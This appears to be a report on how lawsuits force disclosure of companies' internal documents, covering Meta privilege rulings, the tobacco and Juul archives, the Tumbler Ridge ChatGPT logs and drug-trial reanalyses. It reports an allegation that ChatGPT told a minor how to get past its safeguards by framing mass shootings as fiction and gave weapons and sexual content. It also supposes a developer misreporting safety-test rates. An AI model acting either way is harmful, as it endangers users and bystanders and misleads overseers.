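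The latest of the four Washington documents has the same date as this chat, and one of them concerns a presentation on the same subject, so the documents and the chat are probably from the same conversation. If so, judges ruled as follows on much the same material.

| Court | Ruling on the lawyers' comments | What the plaintiffs could use |
|---|---|---|
| Washington DC, October 2025 | Assumed privileged, but the crime-fraud exception applies | All four documents |
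| Los Angeles, January 2026 | Privileged, with no exception unless Meta destroyed or concealed evidence | The research, and the fact that Meta didn't publish it |
| Oakland, magistrate judge, January and May 2026 | Privileged, with no exception | The original slide deck |
| Oakland, trial judge, August 2026 | Business advice, so not privileged | The full chat |

The magistrate judge's order for the original slides, reported in the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026), suggests an easier approach. An investigator who has every draft of a report can compare them to see what was removed, without reading anything the lawyers wrote. Anyone investigating an AI developer should therefore ask for the drafts of its safety reports as well as the final versions.

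A company first decides which of its own documents are privileged, and outsiders can't easily check that decision. During the trial the states asked for a fresh review of all Meta's privilege claims, according to Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial*. In September Gonzalez Rogers ordered a review of 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

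### Meta's accusation against a witness

Meta made its own accusation of spoliation against Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had become one of the plaintiffs' main witnesses on harassment at Instagram. On 7 August 2026 Meta asked Gonzalez Rogers to bar him from the Oakland trial because he had used disappearing messages on Signal to communicate with state attorneys general. Meta said he had ignored a subpoena, a court order and several notices to keep his records, according to MLex's *Meta asks US judge to block Bejar testimony* (2026).

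The Daily Journal's *Whistleblower can testify at social media addiction trial despite deleted Signal messages* (2026) reports that the judge let Béjar testify but warned that she might tell the jury it could assume the lost messages were unfavourable. The messages could affect his credibility, for example if they showed the states shaping his testimony. They don't affect the 2021 survey, which came from Meta's own files. Whistleblowers at AI companies should expect the same scrutiny and turn off disappearing messages before they contact a lawyer or regulator.

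### Does discovery discourage research?

The Meta documents support the worry that lawsuits discourage companies from studying harm or writing it down. In the 2023 chat, an employee said the lawyers' edits were meant "to avoid more facebook files", referring to the Wall Street Journal's series of that name. One of the Washington documents describes lawyers trying to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits.

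The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice regard much of this as ordinary legal advice. They cite a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, and argue that lawyers should stop one employee's speculation from looking like the company's conclusion. That is reasonable when someone writes "this is negligence" in a note, but it is a poor reason to remove a measured difference between what teenagers and adults see.

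OpenAI's staff also have a reason to write less, because their casual messages can end up in court. On 1 October 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over Slack messages and emails in the copyright litigation about the training of its models and its deletion of material obtained from Library Genesis, a collection of pirated books. OpenAI had claimed that the messages were confidential, but she found that most didn't qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The order doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff changed their habits as a result.

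There is also evidence that companies continue internal research despite litigation. Meta's staff produced both 2023 presentations two years after Haugen's disclosures, when the states were already investigating. But outsiders can't count the studies that Meta cancelled or that staff were afraid to propose, so the surviving documents probably understate how much litigation discouraged research.

Hospitals are a more encouraging example. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), the law professor Joanna Schwartz surveyed more than 400 hospital staff responsible for managing risk, legal claims and quality of care. She found that hospitals had become more open about errors despite malpractice suits, which doctors and policymakers had long assumed made hospitals hide their mistakes. Many hospitals also used information from the suits to find problems they had missed.

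The comparison with AI has limits. Her evidence comes largely from hospital staff describing their own institutions. US law also shields many hospital safety reviews from discovery, so hospitals can study some errors without creating evidence for plaintiffs. AI developers have no equivalent protection.

Deliberate ignorance carries legal risks too. In their brief, the school districts accuse Snap, the company behind Snapchat, of "willful blindness" to harms. And weaker discovery wouldn't necessarily make companies more open. Meta ended Project Mercury in 2020 without publishing the results, before Haugen's disclosures and the start of the states' investigation.

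### What other lawsuits have opened at AI companies

Few of the AI companies' internal documents made public so far are about safety, because most come from lawsuits over something else. But they help show which records a court will open. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors are suing over the use of pirated books to train Meta's AI models. In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed redactions in Meta's internal records entry by entry. It upheld those covering lawyers' advice. In one record, however, a non-lawyer employee had changed the status to "LEGAL_REVIEW", and the court held that the text after this change was not privileged because he was only carrying out a business compliance policy.

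An AI developer's safety reviews may well pass through its legal department in the same way. By this reasoning, a form used to assess whether a model is ready for release isn't legal advice just because a lawyer has to approve it.

Gonzalez Rogers also presided over Elon Musk's 2026 trial against OpenAI and Microsoft (MLex, 2026). Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, so his lawyers had much more reason to seek co-founder Greg Brockman's diary than records of how often a model failed a safety test or who approved its release afterwards. Those safety records are more likely to come out in the suits over suicides and shootings, if those cases reach discovery.

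## Making court evidence public: from tobacco files to chat logs

Most of the evidence that companies hand over in discovery never reaches the public. In federal cases, the two sides exchange it directly and file it with the court only when they need it for a motion or a trial. It usually stays under a protective order, which often requires them to return or destroy it when the case ends. Violating the order can be punished as contempt. The parties to a settlement may also sign what Daughety and Reinganum, in *Secrecy and Safety*, call "contracts of silence", private promises not to talk about the case that can lead to damages if broken.

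The duty to destroy documents is a particular problem for outsiders. Once the plaintiffs' lawyers have shredded their copies, the company may hold the only set, and it no longer has to keep them for the lawsuit. A newspaper or researcher who wants the documents should therefore go to court before the case closes. Judges often let outsiders join a lawsuit just to argue about secrecy.

### What a company has to prove

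In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the US Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper, a defendant in the case, from publishing what it had learned in discovery. The justices saw no free-speech right to print the information because the newspaper had obtained it only through court rules that let it demand evidence from the other side.

Such an order requires good cause, and a federal appeals court held in 1986, in a smoker's case against the tobacco company Liggett, that "broad allegations of harm" without specific examples are not enough. But companies rarely have to show good cause for each document. Agreed orders like the one in the opioid litigation usually let each side mark its own documents confidential, and the marking holds until someone challenges it.

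Keeping a document secret is harder to justify once a party files it with the court, because people can't judge a ruling without seeing the papers behind it. Federal courts in the western states require "compelling reasons" backed by specific facts to seal a document that bears on the merits of a case. This standard applies in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based. A trade secret can be a compelling reason, but embarrassment or the prospect of more lawsuits is not enough by itself.

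| Where the document is | What the party seeking secrecy must show in those courts |
|---|---|
| Handed over in discovery but not filed | Good cause |
| Filed with a motion on a side issue, such as a quarrel over search terms | Good cause |
| Filed with a motion about the merits, such as summary judgment | Compelling reasons |
| Used as evidence at trial | Compelling reasons, and judges seldom close a courtroom |

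A plaintiff's lawyer can change which test applies to a document by attaching it to a motion that needs it. A company can avoid the stricter test by settling before anyone files such a motion.

### How the tobacco files came out

Tobacco is the best example of lawsuits opening an industry's files, but opening them took more than 40 years. Smokers and their families began suing in 1954, filed hundreds of cases and collected nothing for four decades. The companies contested everything until their opponents ran out of money. Rose Cipollone, the smoker in the 1986 ruling, died before her case reached trial. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, but an appeal court threw out the award. The family dropped the case in 1992, after their lawyers had spent far more than $400,000 on it.

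In 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received a few thousand pages of internal papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had secretly copied them while sorting files for the company's lawyers. The papers included studies of nicotine and a 1963 note in which Addison Yeaman, the company's top lawyer, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

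Glantz gave the papers to the university's library. Brown & Williamson sued to have them removed but lost, and the California Supreme Court rejected its appeal, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. But a few thousand pages from one company could not show what the rest of the industry knew.

Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the main tobacco companies in August 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies produced millions of documents in discovery. They had built computer indexes of their files for their own lawyers, and Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ordered them to hand over the indexes too. He also rejected their claims of privilege over about 39,000 documents, which a congressional committee then obtained and put online.

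Humphrey would not settle for money alone. In May 1998, as the jury was about to deliberate, the companies agreed to pay the state over $6 billion and to put the documents in two public depositories, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England. Both had to stay open for ten years.

In November 1998, 46 other states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the major US tobacco companies. The companies had to make yearly payments and publish the documents from the states' cases on their own websites. British American Tobacco was not part of this agreement, so at first researchers had to travel to Guildford to see its files. The company ran the reading room there, which made the right to see the documents less useful. Glantz, in *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*, recalls the company spying on researchers.

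The federal government had also sued under a racketeering law. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had misled the public for years about the dangers of smoking. The case extended until 2021 their duty to publish documents from smoking and health lawsuits. Unlike the settlements, her judgment contained findings about what the documents proved.

The searchable archive at UCSF opened in 2002 with 40 million pages. A foundation created under the Master Settlement Agreement paid for it, and UCSF added the Guildford papers in 2008 with money from other sources. At first the search covered only the descriptions written to keep track of the documents during the lawsuits, according to Internet For Lawyers' *University Posts Over 50 Years of Tobacco Industry Documents*. The pages were scanned images, so without those descriptions early users would have had no practical way to search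 them.

### What researchers found in the archive

Some of the archive's most useful documents are about experiments. In the 1980s Philip Morris tested smoke on rats at a laboratory in Germany without publicising its connection to the lab. In 2005 Suzaynn Schick and Glantz pieced together the unpublished results from the company's files. They found that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette, which makes up most second-hand smoke, was about four times as toxic per gram as the smoke a smoker inhales. Other scientists could have run similar experiments, but without the files they could not have learned that Philip Morris had the results while the public was still arguing over second-hand smoke.

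The other discovery was that Philip Morris scientists had changed how they measured toxic chemicals after seeing their test results. In 2002 they published tests of 333 cigarette additives and reported no important increase in toxicity. Marcia Wertz and colleagues found the original plan for the tests in the archive and published their reanalysis in 2011. The plan called for measuring toxic chemicals per cigarette, but the scientists had switched to measuring them per milligram of particles in the smoke.

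The additives increased both the particles and the toxic chemicals in the smoke, so dividing the chemicals by the particles hid much of the increase. If both rise by 20 percent, the ratio doesn't change, although the smoker inhales 20 percent more of the chemical. Measured per cigarette, 15 of the harmful chemicals had risen by 20 percent or more. The published papers alone could not have shown that the scientists changed the measure after seeing the results.

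A chatbot developer could do something similar, for example by reporting the rate of dangerous answers per message when its test plan specified the rate per user. Anyone negotiating the release of an AI company's documents should therefore ask for test plans as well as results.

According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library (2023), 1,145 publications had cited its industry documents by January 2023, when the collection also covered food and opioids. The archive lacks documents that the companies destroyed before the lawsuits or successfully withheld as privileged, so failing to find evidence there that a company knew something is only weak evidence that it didn't.

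### Repeating it with Juul

Lawsuits against the e-cigarette maker Juul show that the tobacco result could be repeated, but also that a promise to publish can take years to carry out. North Carolina settled with Juul in June 2021 on condition that the company's documents became public. Juul had 12 months to list every document it wanted to redact or withhold. Two years after the settlement, Glantz (2023) complained in *Federal judge orders Philip Morris to release documents from Juul litigation* that no public depository had any of the company's documents. He suspected that the state and Juul might be arguing over redactions.

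A $1 million project run by the University of North Carolina eventually put the first 280,000 documents online, according to the UNC Gillings School of Public Health. A later $462 million settlement with several other states required Juul to put $5 million of the total toward a public repository, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. The collection has since grown to 4.9 million documents, according to Glantz's *UCSF Makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*. If those two sums covered most of the work, publishing cost a little over a dollar per document.

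In May 2024, STAT News used the collection to report that two New York University professors who had defended vaping had not disclosed their ties to Juul in their published papers, and several journals then issued clarifications (Glantz, 2024, *UCSF releases 350k more Juul documents bringing total to over 2.2 million*).

A trial alone makes far fewer documents public. Minnesota took Juul to trial in 2023 before settling, and contributed trial transcripts and 194 exhibits to the archive, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Juul Labs Collection*. Exhibits are useful because lawyers have picked out the documents they consider most important, but a researcher with a different question needs the documents the lawyers left out.

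The wording of a settlement affects how quickly the documents become public. In *How industry documents are made public matters*, Glantz (2021) recommends that lawyers negotiating a release use the library's detailed specifications, because vague terms raise the cost and let companies withhold important material. For an AI company, the specifications would also have to cover documents that tobacco companies never had, such as automated test results and dated copies of each model's hidden instructions.

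### What Meta agreed to disclose

The states that settled with Meta in August 2026 seem to have chosen supervision of its future conduct over an archive of its documents. The trial had started only eight days earlier, so many of the documents from discovery had probably not come up in court.

An independent auditor checks whether Meta complies with the settlement. The auditor has "expansive access to information and resources" and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The auditor also works with a bipartisan committee of six attorneys general. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers and others regard the auditor as a key part of the deal, and that New Mexico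 failed to get an equivalent in its own case.

The California announcement lists the settlement's main terms, including time limits for teenagers and a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic procedures, but doesn't mention a release of Meta's internal documents. The list may be incomplete, and only the text of the judgment could confirm whether a release is required. However, Attorney General Rob Bonta praised the deal for its "real transparency" and would have had good reason to mention a public archive. The announcement also promises "regular reporting" by the auditor but doesn't specify how much of it the public will see.

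| Settlement or judgment | What the public gets | How the publication is paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota and the tobacco companies, 1998 | Documents from the case, in two depositories | By the companies |
| 46 states and the tobacco companies, 1998 | Documents from the states' cases, on company websites | By the companies; settlement money later funds the UCSF archive |
| Federal racketeering case, 2006 | Documents from smoking and health lawsuits until 2021 | By the companies |
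| North Carolina and Juul, 2021 | Juul's internal documents | Through a $1 million university project |
| Several states and Juul, 2023 | Documents from Juul and others | With $5 million from Juul |
| States and Meta, 2026 | No document release among the announced terms | Not applicable |

An auditor inside the company can test whether Instagram's new safeguards work and demand an explanation if they fail. Old memos would not show whether they work. The same would be true of a chatbot that changes every few weeks. However, outsiders have to trust the auditor's conclusions, whereas anyone can read the evidence in the tobacco archive and disagree. Wertz and colleagues reanalysed the additive tests nine years after Philip Morris published them, which nobody could have done from an auditor's summary.

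### Does secrecy make products less safe?

Burch and Lahav argue that lawsuits improve safety by bringing out information. If they are right, secret settlements make products more dangerous. Daughety and Reinganum tested the logic of that idea with a mathematical model.

In their model, a company buys a production technology without knowing how safe it will be. Each unit it makes has a probability *θ* of causing no harm. After selling to *N* customers, the company learns *θ* from their complaints. It can then keep the technology for a second round of sales or pay *t* for a new one whose expected safety is the average, *μ*.

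An injury costs the customer *δ*. With probability *λ*, the customer can prove that the product caused it and receives a settlement, which costs the two sides *k* in total to negotiate. Each injury therefore causes an expected loss of *L* = *δ* + *λk*. The company pays some of this loss in settlements and bears the rest through a lower price, because customers pay less for a product that may hurt them.

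The company expects a new technology to save *N*(*μ* − *θ*)*L* in losses, so it buys one only if this exceeds *t*, and keeps the old one whenever *θ* is at least *μ* − *t*/(*NL*). Confidential settlements prevent injured customers from learning about each other's cases and sharing evidence, which lowers *λ* and therefore *L*. As a result, the company keeps some dangerous technologies it would otherwise have replaced.

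Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 10,000 customers, an injury costs $10,000, and a settlement costs $4,000 to negotiate. Replacing the company's current technology costs $660,000, and the new technology injures 1 percent of customers on average. If half of the injured customers can prove their case, the company's expected cost per injury, *L*, is $12,000, and it replaces any technology that injures more than 1.55 percent of customers. If secrecy reduces the share who can prove their case to a quarter, *L* falls to $11,000 and the threshold rises to 1.6 percent. The difference is small because the company already bears the cost of the injuries through settlements and the lower price, so secrecy changes only the expected cost of negotiating.

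Daughety and Reinganum find another effect that doesn't depend on weaker lawsuits. When settlements are secret, customers can't see earlier complaints and have to judge safety by the price. The maker of a safe product charges more, but the maker of a dangerous one would copy that price if doing so didn't reduce its sales. In the model's main version, customers guard against this by buying less often at higher prices. The safest products therefore lose the most sales, and the average safety of the products sold falls.

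Those lost sales give a company a reason to choose openness and pay an auditor to make the promise believable. General Electric did something similar when selling large turbines. It hired an accounting firm to confirm that early buyers got the same price cuts as later ones. But the more secrecy helps a company defeat lawsuits, the less it gains from openness, and it may refuse even a free audit. Daughety and Reinganum observe that few companies, if any, commit to openness.

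The model fits chatbots only in part. Many people use a chatbot for free, so they can't judge its safety by its price. Some of the people chatbots may have harmed, such as Jane Doe and the families in Tumbler Ridge, were not users. In the model, a company doesn't bear the full cost of injuries to bystanders, so it keeps dangerous technologies too long whether or not settlements are secret. Secrecy can even protect bystanders, because it makes customers wary and they buy less of the product. The model shows how secrecy could reduce safety, but it includes no data for estimating the size of the effect.

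### The case for secrecy

Supporters of confidential settlements argue that many cases would not settle without them. A grieving family may prefer money now to documents in five years. If judges only stopped sealing settlements, the parties could put the same terms in a private contract, which judges would control even less. Daughety and Reinganum conclude that a ban on confidential settlements would work only if courts also refused to enforce those contracts. Injured people would then have less to bargain with, since a company could no longer pay them for silence.

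Another worry is that sharing documents between plaintiffs encourages nuisance suits, which people bring mainly to extract a payment. But it also spares people with good cases from paying to find the same evidence again. Rose Cipollone's lawyers had to fight the tobacco industry at their own expense, and later plaintiffs would have benefited from what they found.

Trade secrets justify secrecy more strongly for an AI company's documents than for a 30-year-old memo about nicotine. Publishing the details of a safety filter could help people get around it, and competitors might copy training methods described in the documents. Both concerns weaken once the company has replaced the filter or withdrawn the model. A judge can often deal with them by redacting a few passages or delaying publication.

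Privacy is the hardest problem. The tobacco archive consists mostly of business papers, while conversation logs are full of the private details that OpenAI cited in the copyright case. Putting everything online, as was done with the tobacco files, would suit an AI company's test results and staff memos far better than its users' chats.

### The Tumbler Ridge chat logs

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered on 3 December 2026 that most of Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had wanted them all sealed. Corley applied the stricter test for filed documents and found that OpenAI and Altman had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's right of access, according to The Canadian Press. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate"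 because the press had already reported many of the conversations.

OpenAI had cited the police investigation in Canada and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons for sealing. Corley noted that the police had not asked her to seal anything and that the province opposed sealing. She dismissed the argument about privacy law as a "vague reference". Although the motions had been pending for more than a month, nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest.

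OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law that bars certain online services from disclosing the contents of their users' communications. Email providers and social networks regularly use it to refuse civil subpoenas for people's messages. If it covered ChatGPT, someone like Jane Doe might be unable to get another person's chats from OpenAI without that person's consent. Corley held only that OpenAI had failed to show that the law applied, so another company could still make a better argument that it covers a chatbot.

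The privacy question was easier here than it will be in most cases. The user was dead, and the survivors and victims' relatives were among the plaintiffs. Their interest in learning what happened counted in favour of publication. A living user whose chats become evidence in somebody else's lawsuit would have a much stronger claim to privacy. So would a classmate or relative whom the user had described, and that person may not know the log exists.

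The plaintiffs themselves asked for two kinds of redaction. Corley agreed to seal "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives and other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for doing so. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems, and its alleged responses to her requests for violent sexual fantasies are a central issue in the cases.

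With the published logs, outsiders can check claims that had come only from the two sides or from unnamed sources. They can count the refusals and suggestions to seek help that OpenAI cites, and read what ChatGPT wrote in between. They can also check a *Mother Jones* report that the chatbot advised the user on how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction.

The redacted weapons passages may contain ChatGPT's most dangerous answers, but readers can't tell whether it gave the user working instructions, general facts from an encyclopedia or advice that would have failed. Publishing the instructions would be reckless if they work. Corley could instead let an independent weapons expert read the sealed passages and publish an assessment of their accuracy and how much they added to what the user could have found elsewhere.

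## Re-examining a company's own tests: the drug cases

Outsiders have reanalysed drug companies' experiments much as Wertz and colleagues reanalysed Philip Morris's additive tests. A company tests a new drug in a clinical trial, publishes a paper of a few pages and keeps each patient's records. Doctors usually see only the paper, but a lawsuit can force the company to disclose the records.

In January 2007, two Harvard doctors, Kesselheim and Avorn, argued in *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* that lawsuits had helped to reveal the dangers of eight widely used drugs. One was troglitazone, a diabetes drug that could destroy the liver. Raised liver enzymes are a sign of liver damage, and the drug's maker had put all patients with at least three times the normal level into one category, even though some had more than 20 times the normal level. A pass-or-fail score on a chatbot's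 safety test would similarly hide how severe a failure was.

Lawyers also found a memo about Bayer's cholesterol drug cerivastatin, which the company withdrew after 31 deaths. In it, a company official wrote about giving bad news to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator: "if we don't have it, we can't give it to them".

Kesselheim and Avorn call plaintiffs and their lawyers "drug safety researchers of last resort". They chose drugs that had already ended up in court, so their article can't show how often a lawsuit reveals anything useful. They also accept that new trials and doctors' experience were changing opinion about the same drugs while the lawsuits were under way. Looking at single cases in more detail helps in judging how much the lawsuits added.

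### Paroxetine and Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran Study 329 to test whether its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, helped depressed teenagers. From 1994, 12 centres in the United States and Canada gave 275 patients aged 12 to 18 either paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and colleagues published the results and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

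The company's staff had been less confident. In an internal memo from October 1998, they wrote that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work in teenagers. The memo became public in early 2004. That June, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud over the trial data it had withheld. GSK settled in August for $2.5 million and agreed to put summaries of its trials online.

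Regulators issued the first warnings about antidepressants before Spitzer filed the New York suit. In June 2003, after GSK sent them its data, British regulators warned doctors not to give paroxetine to under-18s. The FDA issued a health advisory on 22 March 2004, more than two months before Spitzer sued. Kesselheim and Avorn write that this advisory followed the New York case, but their own reference list gives the March date. Spitzer's suit did lead to the published summaries.

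Correcting the paper itself took much longer. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) went back to the protocol, the plan researchers write before a trial to set out what they will measure and how they will analyse it. One of its two main measures was the change in a depression score that runs from 0 to 52. On average the score fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo, a difference of 1.6. The protocol had set 4 points as a difference large enough to matter to patients. Le Noury and colleagues' margins of error for the two groups imply a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.7 to 3.9 for the difference, so even its upper end is just below 4.

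Paroxetine looked successful in Keller's paper because of four measures that were not in the protocol, the only ones on which it did significantly better. According to the company's internal report, these measures came from an analysis plan that staff wrote about two months before they learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan and never got it.

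The date of the plan matters because the internal report compared the groups on 28 measures. Even if paroxetine did nothing, each measure would have about a 1 in 40 chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck at the usual threshold. If the measures were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − (39/40)^28, or 51 percent. The real figure is lower because measures of depression overlap, but a company that chooses its measures after seeing the results can easily find a few that look good.

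To count the harms again, the team needed the case report forms, where the trial's doctors had recorded what happened to each patient. After negotiation, GSK put about 77,000 pages of them on a restricted website with the names removed. The team used the forms of 34 percent of the patients and found suicidal events the company had filed under vaguer labels such as "mood lability", according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. They counted 11 patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour among the 93 on paroxetine, while Keller's paper had reported five. The 87 patients on placebo included one or two.

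The numbers are small, and the forms the team didn't read may contain more events in any of the groups. A larger FDA analysis supports the direction of the result but suggests a smaller effect. The agency pooled 24 trials of antidepressants in children and teenagers and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4 percent of those on a drug and 2 percent on a placebo. It ordered its strongest kind of warning in October 2004.

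Doctors therefore had a warning within about three years of Keller's paper, but the corrected analysis came 14 years after the paper and 18 years after the last patient finished the eight weeks. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for teenagers. The journal first attached an expression of concern to the paper in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued its owner and publisher (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). A judge later dismissed the suit (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*).

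GSK has said that the paper reflects the "honestly-held views" of its authors. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites documents from another lawsuit that suggest a medical communications company wrote every draft of the GSK paper. Its authors deny that it was ghostwritten.

### Rofecoxib and the heart attacks

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 until September 2004. It withdrew the drug because a trial had found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. Lawsuits then uncovered evidence about what Merck had known earlier.

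In the VIGOR trial, about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000, with 17 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib and four among those on naproxen. The true number for rofecoxib was 20. Kesselheim and Avorn write that the public learned of the three omitted heart attacks through a subpoena five years later.

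The three heart attacks missing from the paper had been public since February 2001, when the FDA posted figures that included them. The subpoena produced a Merck memo of July 2000, which showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known about them more than four months before publication. The journal's editors had assumed that the authors learned of them too late to include them, and they published an expression of concern in December 2005. The authors replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance. The editors objected that the cut-off for heart problems fell a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, where rofecoxib had the advantage, and that the paper hadn't mentioned the difference.

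The three cases barely change the estimated danger, raising the ratio of heart attacks from 4.25 to 5, but they affect what a reader can conclude about the authors. Merck attributed the result to naproxen protecting the heart, which VIGOR could not test because it had no placebo group.

Merck also ran placebo-controlled trials to test whether rofecoxib slowed Alzheimer's disease. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal used documents from the litigation to study the deaths in two of them. They reported in *JAMA* in 2008 that Merck's own analysis of April 2001 had found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo. That analysis counted everyone who had entered the trials, including people who had stopped taking the drug. In July 2001 Merck gave the FDA an analysis that left out deaths long after a patient's last dose. It listed 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on the placebo,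 so the ratio of deaths fell from nearly three to about 1.7.

Leaving out later deaths can hide a danger, because people who feel ill often stop taking a drug before they die. But the omission can't explain the whole change, because the placebo group had more deaths in the narrower count. The two analyses must also have used data from different dates or patients. The public learned of the April analysis seven years after Merck made it, when the drug was already off the market.

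In a 2009 paper in the *Archives of Internal Medicine*, Joseph Ross and colleagues asked when Merck could have detected rofecoxib's heart risk by combining all its placebo trials. They used patient-level data from the litigation, covering 30 trials with more than 20,000 people, and repeated the calculation with the data that would have been available on successive dates. The ratio in the table compares the rate of heart attacks, strokes, other clotting events and deaths on rofecoxib with the rate on the placebo. The last column gives the chance of a difference at least this large if rofecoxib had no effect.

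| Data available by | Ratio | Chance if the drug had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 7 percent |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 5 percent |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 2 percent |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | Under 0.1 percent |

By this calculation, Merck had reason to worry more than three years before it withdrew the drug. The early figures are weaker than they look, because repeatedly checking accumulating data raises the chance of a false alarm. Still, the ratio was above one at every check, and Merck could have run the same calculation on its own data in 2001.

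Ross and colleagues also studied who had written the papers on rofecoxib. In about 250 documents, they found that Merck staff and hired writers prepared manuscripts, then recruited university researchers to be listed as authors, often first. Only half of 72 review articles on the drug disclosed Merck's sponsorship or whether the author had received money from the company.

### Gabapentin and the changed outcomes

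The main harm in the third case was that patients took, and insurers paid for, a drug with poor evidence that it would help. The FDA had approved gabapentin, sold as Neurontin, for epilepsy. Its maker, Parke-Davis, also promoted it for migraine, bipolar disorder and various kinds of pain. David Franklin, a scientist who had worked for the company, sued over this in 1996. Parke-Davis's parent company pleaded guilty in 2004 to promoting unapproved uses and agreed to pay $430 million in fines and settlements.

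Later lawsuits against Pfizer, which had by then bought the business, produced the protocols and internal reports of 20 trials of these unapproved uses. In a 2009 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Swaroop Vedula and colleagues compared these documents with the published papers. Only 12 of the 20 trials had been published in full, and eight of those 12 papers gave a different main outcome from the one in the protocol. The protocols for those 12 trials named 21 main outcomes. The papers omitted six of these and reported four only as secondary results.

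The changes consistently made gabapentin look better. When a trial failed on the main outcome in its protocol, the company either didn't publish it in full or published it with a different main outcome. A reader of the papers alone could not have noticed this, because each paper presented its outcome as the planned one. The comparison appeared 13 years after Franklin sued. Some changes may have had an innocent explanation in a document missing from the court files, but that would not explain the overall pattern.

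### Paid experts and weak science

Plaintiffs' lawyers had paid many of the people who made these discoveries. Psaty, Kronmal and Ross had worked as consultants for people suing Merck. Kay Dickersin, who wrote the gabapentin comparison with Vedula, had been an expert witness against Pfizer, and two members of the Study 329 team had worked for plaintiffs suing GSK.

Payment matters more when a finding depends on judgement. Anyone with both documents can easily check whether a protocol and a paper name the same main outcome. But someone has to judge whether a doctor's note describes a suicidal act, and an expert who expects to find such acts may see more of them. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that doubts about the original paper brought some of them together, and they made their data available so others could repeat the work.

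The choice of documents can also mislead. Lawyers collect documents that help their case, so 250 documents about ghostwriting can prove that Merck did it but can't show what share of its articles were ghostwritten. The count of disclosures in review articles is better evidence on this point, because Ross and colleagues checked the published articles themselves.

Some drug litigation has done harm. Bendectin was a pill for nausea in pregnancy. Hundreds of families sued its maker, Merrell Dow, because they believed the drug had caused birth defects. The company stopped selling it in 1983, although it won most of the cases that reached a verdict. By the time one of the suits, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, reached the US Supreme Court in 1993, more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients had found no sign that Bendectin caused birth defects. The FDA approved the same combination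 of ingredients again in 2013.

The plaintiffs' experts in *Daubert* had also reanalysed published studies and claimed to find a link that the original researchers had missed. The Supreme Court told judges to examine whether an expert's methods are scientifically sound before a jury hears the results. An appeal court then rejected the experts' evidence, partly because they had produced it for the lawsuit and never published it. The Study 329 team had a much stronger case, because it submitted its work to other scientists for review and followed a plan that the company had written before the clinical trial.

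Silicone breast implants are a harder example because the same lawsuits produced useful documents and a false theory of what those documents meant. Claims that implants caused diseases of the immune system drove the manufacturer Dow Corning into bankruptcy in 1995, and four years later the US Institute of Medicine found no good evidence for them. But implants did rupture and cause local problems, and the company's internal papers showed that its staff had worried about leaks.

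### The same problem with AI tests

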